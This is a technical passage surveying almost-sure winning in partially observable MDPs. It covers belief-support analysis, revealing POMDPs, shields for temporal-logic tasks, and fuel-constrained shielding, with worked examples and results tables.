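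The converse holds for weakly revealing POMDPs with priorities 0, 1 and 2, which cover Büchi and coBüchi conditions. If such a POMDP has an almost-sure policy, so does its belief-support MDP. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, the converse can fail, and the problem becomes undecidable.

Belly and colleagues demonstrate this failure with a process that runs in rounds. Each round starts in a visible state, then has an early phase and a late phase, which look the same to the agent. The agent can wait or commit. Committing fails in the early phase and succeeds in the late one, and either way a new round begins. The agent must succeed infinitely often and fail only finitely often.

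If the agent waits in the early phase, the process returns to the start with probability 1/2, stays early with probability 1/4 and becomes late with probability 1/4. If it waits in the late phase, the process returns to the start or stays late with equal probability. Each wait without a return to the start halves the chance that the phase is still early. The agent can therefore commit after one such wait in the first round, two in a row in the second, and so on. Its chance of failing in round n is 2⁻ⁿ, so it fails once on average over the infinite run.

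This policy needs an unbounded counter. The belief-support MDP has no winning policy because waiting more than once does not change the support.

Whether the agent can win also depends on the exact probabilities, so the graph of the POMDP is no longer enough to decide it. Suppose the early phase now returns to the start with probability 0.2, stays early with probability 0.6 and becomes late with probability 0.2, while the late phase returns to the start with probability 0.8. The same transitions are possible as before, but a long wait is now evidence for the early phase, and the probability of being in that phase never falls below one half. Every commitment fails with at least that probability, so no policy can satisfy the task.

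A stronger condition avoids this problem. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state, like the rare sound in the winnable tiger problem. Belly and colleagues prove that the belief-support MDP gives the correct answer for all parity conditions in such POMDPs. A program can examine each transition to check, in polynomial time, whether a POMDP is strongly revealing.

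For the same class, *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success in exponential time, and that some policy achieves this probability. So if policies can get arbitrarily close to success with probability 1, some policy reaches it, unlike in the original tiger problem.

Supports are also enough if the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in, like a rover that knows its position but not which rocks are valuable. The set of possible environments can only shrink, so the agent never loses information. Suilen (2024) proves in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* that policies based on this set and the current state are sufficient for Rabin conditions, which include parity conditions. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved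 with polynomial memory.

Supports may not be enough for a shield even when they are enough for a policy. Suppose a robot must eventually stop using a certain corridor. It can always stop later, so every support remains winning, and a shield that only keeps the robot inside the winning region lets it use the corridor forever. This can happen even if the robot observes the full state. The shield needs extra memory, such as a step counter that determines when to close the corridor.

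### Certified policies for full temporal logic

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) turns every LTL task into a Büchi condition with an automaton that can guess. For ◇□A, the agent may declare once that it will stay in A from now on, and leaving A afterwards counts as failure. The agent then needs to remember only supports, but some winning policies are lost. In the six-state example, the alternating agent almost surely stops visiting Y and Y′, but it can never be certain that it has made its last visit, so it can never safely make the declaration.

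The product has too many supports to examine them all, so the method restricts the search:

1. Treat the product as fully observable and find the sets of states in which the agent can stay forever while visiting accepting states infinitely often.
2. Keep only supports that contain a state from one of these sets.
3. Find groups of these supports in which the agent can stay forever and reach every support from every other.
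4. For each group, track pairs of true state and support. Accept the group if every pair has a path to states where the agent can keep visiting accepting states.

The accepted groups are meant to be sufficient because an agent that starts in any other winning support can almost surely reach one of them. To build a shield, the designer has to add those other supports by solving a reach-avoid problem, and can then construct the shield as for any Büchi condition.

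However, the published algorithm skips the fourth step if a group contains a support with only accepting states, so it can miss hidden traps. In the four-state example, suppose the goal leads back to state 0, and a second action leads from state 2 to the goal but from state 1 to a forbidden state. The supports {0}, {1, 2} and {3} form a group, and {3} is accepting, so the algorithm certifies all three. But the second action is not safe in {1, 2}, and without it, the agent eventually gets stuck in state 2. Checking the pairs for every group would prevent this error.

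Outside the winning region, the method searches for the winning support that contains the most probability. In one small test, the agent reaches a belief that assigns probability 0.8 to a winning state and 0.2 to a losing one. It then follows the policy for the winning state, which guarantees success with probability 0.8. An older method that rewards individual states predicted a success probability of 1 for the same problem, but its policy never satisfied the task.

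The planner is a version of POMCP that stores the exact support in each node. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Product states | Finding supports | Planning | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: reach C and stay there | 180 | 0.02 s | 53 s | 0.707 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4: take a good rock, then exit | 1,024 | 42 s | 79 s | 0.453 |
| Rocks, 7 × 7: the same | 3,136 | 105 s | 129 s | 0.180 |
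| Grid, 50 × 50: reach the goal, avoid traps | 7,500 | 11 s | 82 s | 0.334 |
| Grid, 50 × 50: reach it infinitely often, avoid traps | 5,000 | 1.8 s | 68 s | 0.530 |
| Grid, 120 × 120: reach the goal, avoid traps | 43,200 | 191 s | 183 s | 0.000 |
| Grid, 120 × 120: reach it infinitely often, avoid traps | 28,800 | 66 s | 184 s | 0.058 |

Finding the supports remained feasible in the largest grid, but the planner rarely or never succeeded there. It was also far from optimal in the 50 × 50 grid. Any run that reaches the goal infinitely often also reaches it once, so the best probability for the easier task is at least 0.530, but the planner achieved only 0.334. The paper attributes this to the easier task's larger automaton, which requires a deeper search.

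### Agents that must not run out of fuel

Ajdarów and colleagues combined a planner with fuel shields for agents that can refill only at certain states and must reach a goal almost surely. The agent knows its fuel level and can recognise a filling station, but it may not know its own exact location.

A designer could include the fuel level in the state and compute an ordinary reach-avoid shield, but with a capacity of 1,000 units this would make the model about 1,000 times larger. Ajdarów and colleagues instead store one number for each support and action, the minimum fuel level at which the action is safe. One number is enough because extra fuel never makes a safe action unsafe.

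An efficient algorithm for computing these fuel levels already existed for agents that see the state, but it gives wrong answers when applied to supports. In the paper's example, the agent moves from its start to p or q, which look alike. One action leads from p to r and from q to t, and the other leads from p to t and from q to r. Both r and t are filling stations and look alike, but the agent can reach the goal only from r. It has to guess which action to take, and if it ends up in t, it can refill forever without reaching the goal.

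An algorithm that tracks only supports misses this trap, because {r, t} seems to lead to the goal eventually. Adding the true state to each support causes a different error. The algorithm for fully observable problems then lets the agent choose one action in p and the other in q, although the agent cannot tell p and q apart.

The solution is to compute, for each pair of true state and support, the fuel needed to have any chance of reaching the goal without running out. Seeing the true state gives no advantage here, because an agent that guesses at random also has some chance of choosing correctly. If a pair at a filling station has no chance at any fuel level, the program stops treating that support as a filling station. An agent that stayed there would now run out of fuel, so the program avoids the support. The program repeats these steps until nothing changes.

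Ajdarów and colleagues prove that the resulting shield allows every action that a safe, goal-reaching policy might take and blocks all others. The shield follows directly from the computed fuel levels and needs only the belief support and the current fuel level as input.

Besides the 12 × 12 underwater grid and the Manhattan test, the experiments tried the shielded planner on other grid sizes and on a version of the tiger problem in which listening uses energy and gives the right answer only 60 percent of the time.

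| Test | Never ran out: no shield | Never ran out: shield | Reached goal: no shield | Reached goal: shield | Computing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 86.8% | 100% | 48.5% | 57.3% | under 1 s |
| Underwater, 8 × 8 | 61% | 100% | 60% | 98% | 11 s |
| Underwater, 16 × 16 | 4% | 100% | 3% | 87% | 215 s |
| Underwater, 20 × 20 | 6% | 100% | 5% | 87% | 494 s |

The unshielded planner is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it ignores the fuel level and learns about fuel only through simulated breakdowns. In the tiger test, opening either door counts as reaching the goal, so the shielded agent's higher rate of reaching it does not show that the agent chose better. Its average cost was 1,020, compared with 915 without the shield, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

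The shield for the electric car in Manhattan took only 65 seconds to compute, even though the model has 22,434 states, compared with 400 in the largest underwater grid. The car observes its location, and only the traffic level (low, medium or peak) is hidden. At most three states therefore produce the same observation, and they form only seven supports.
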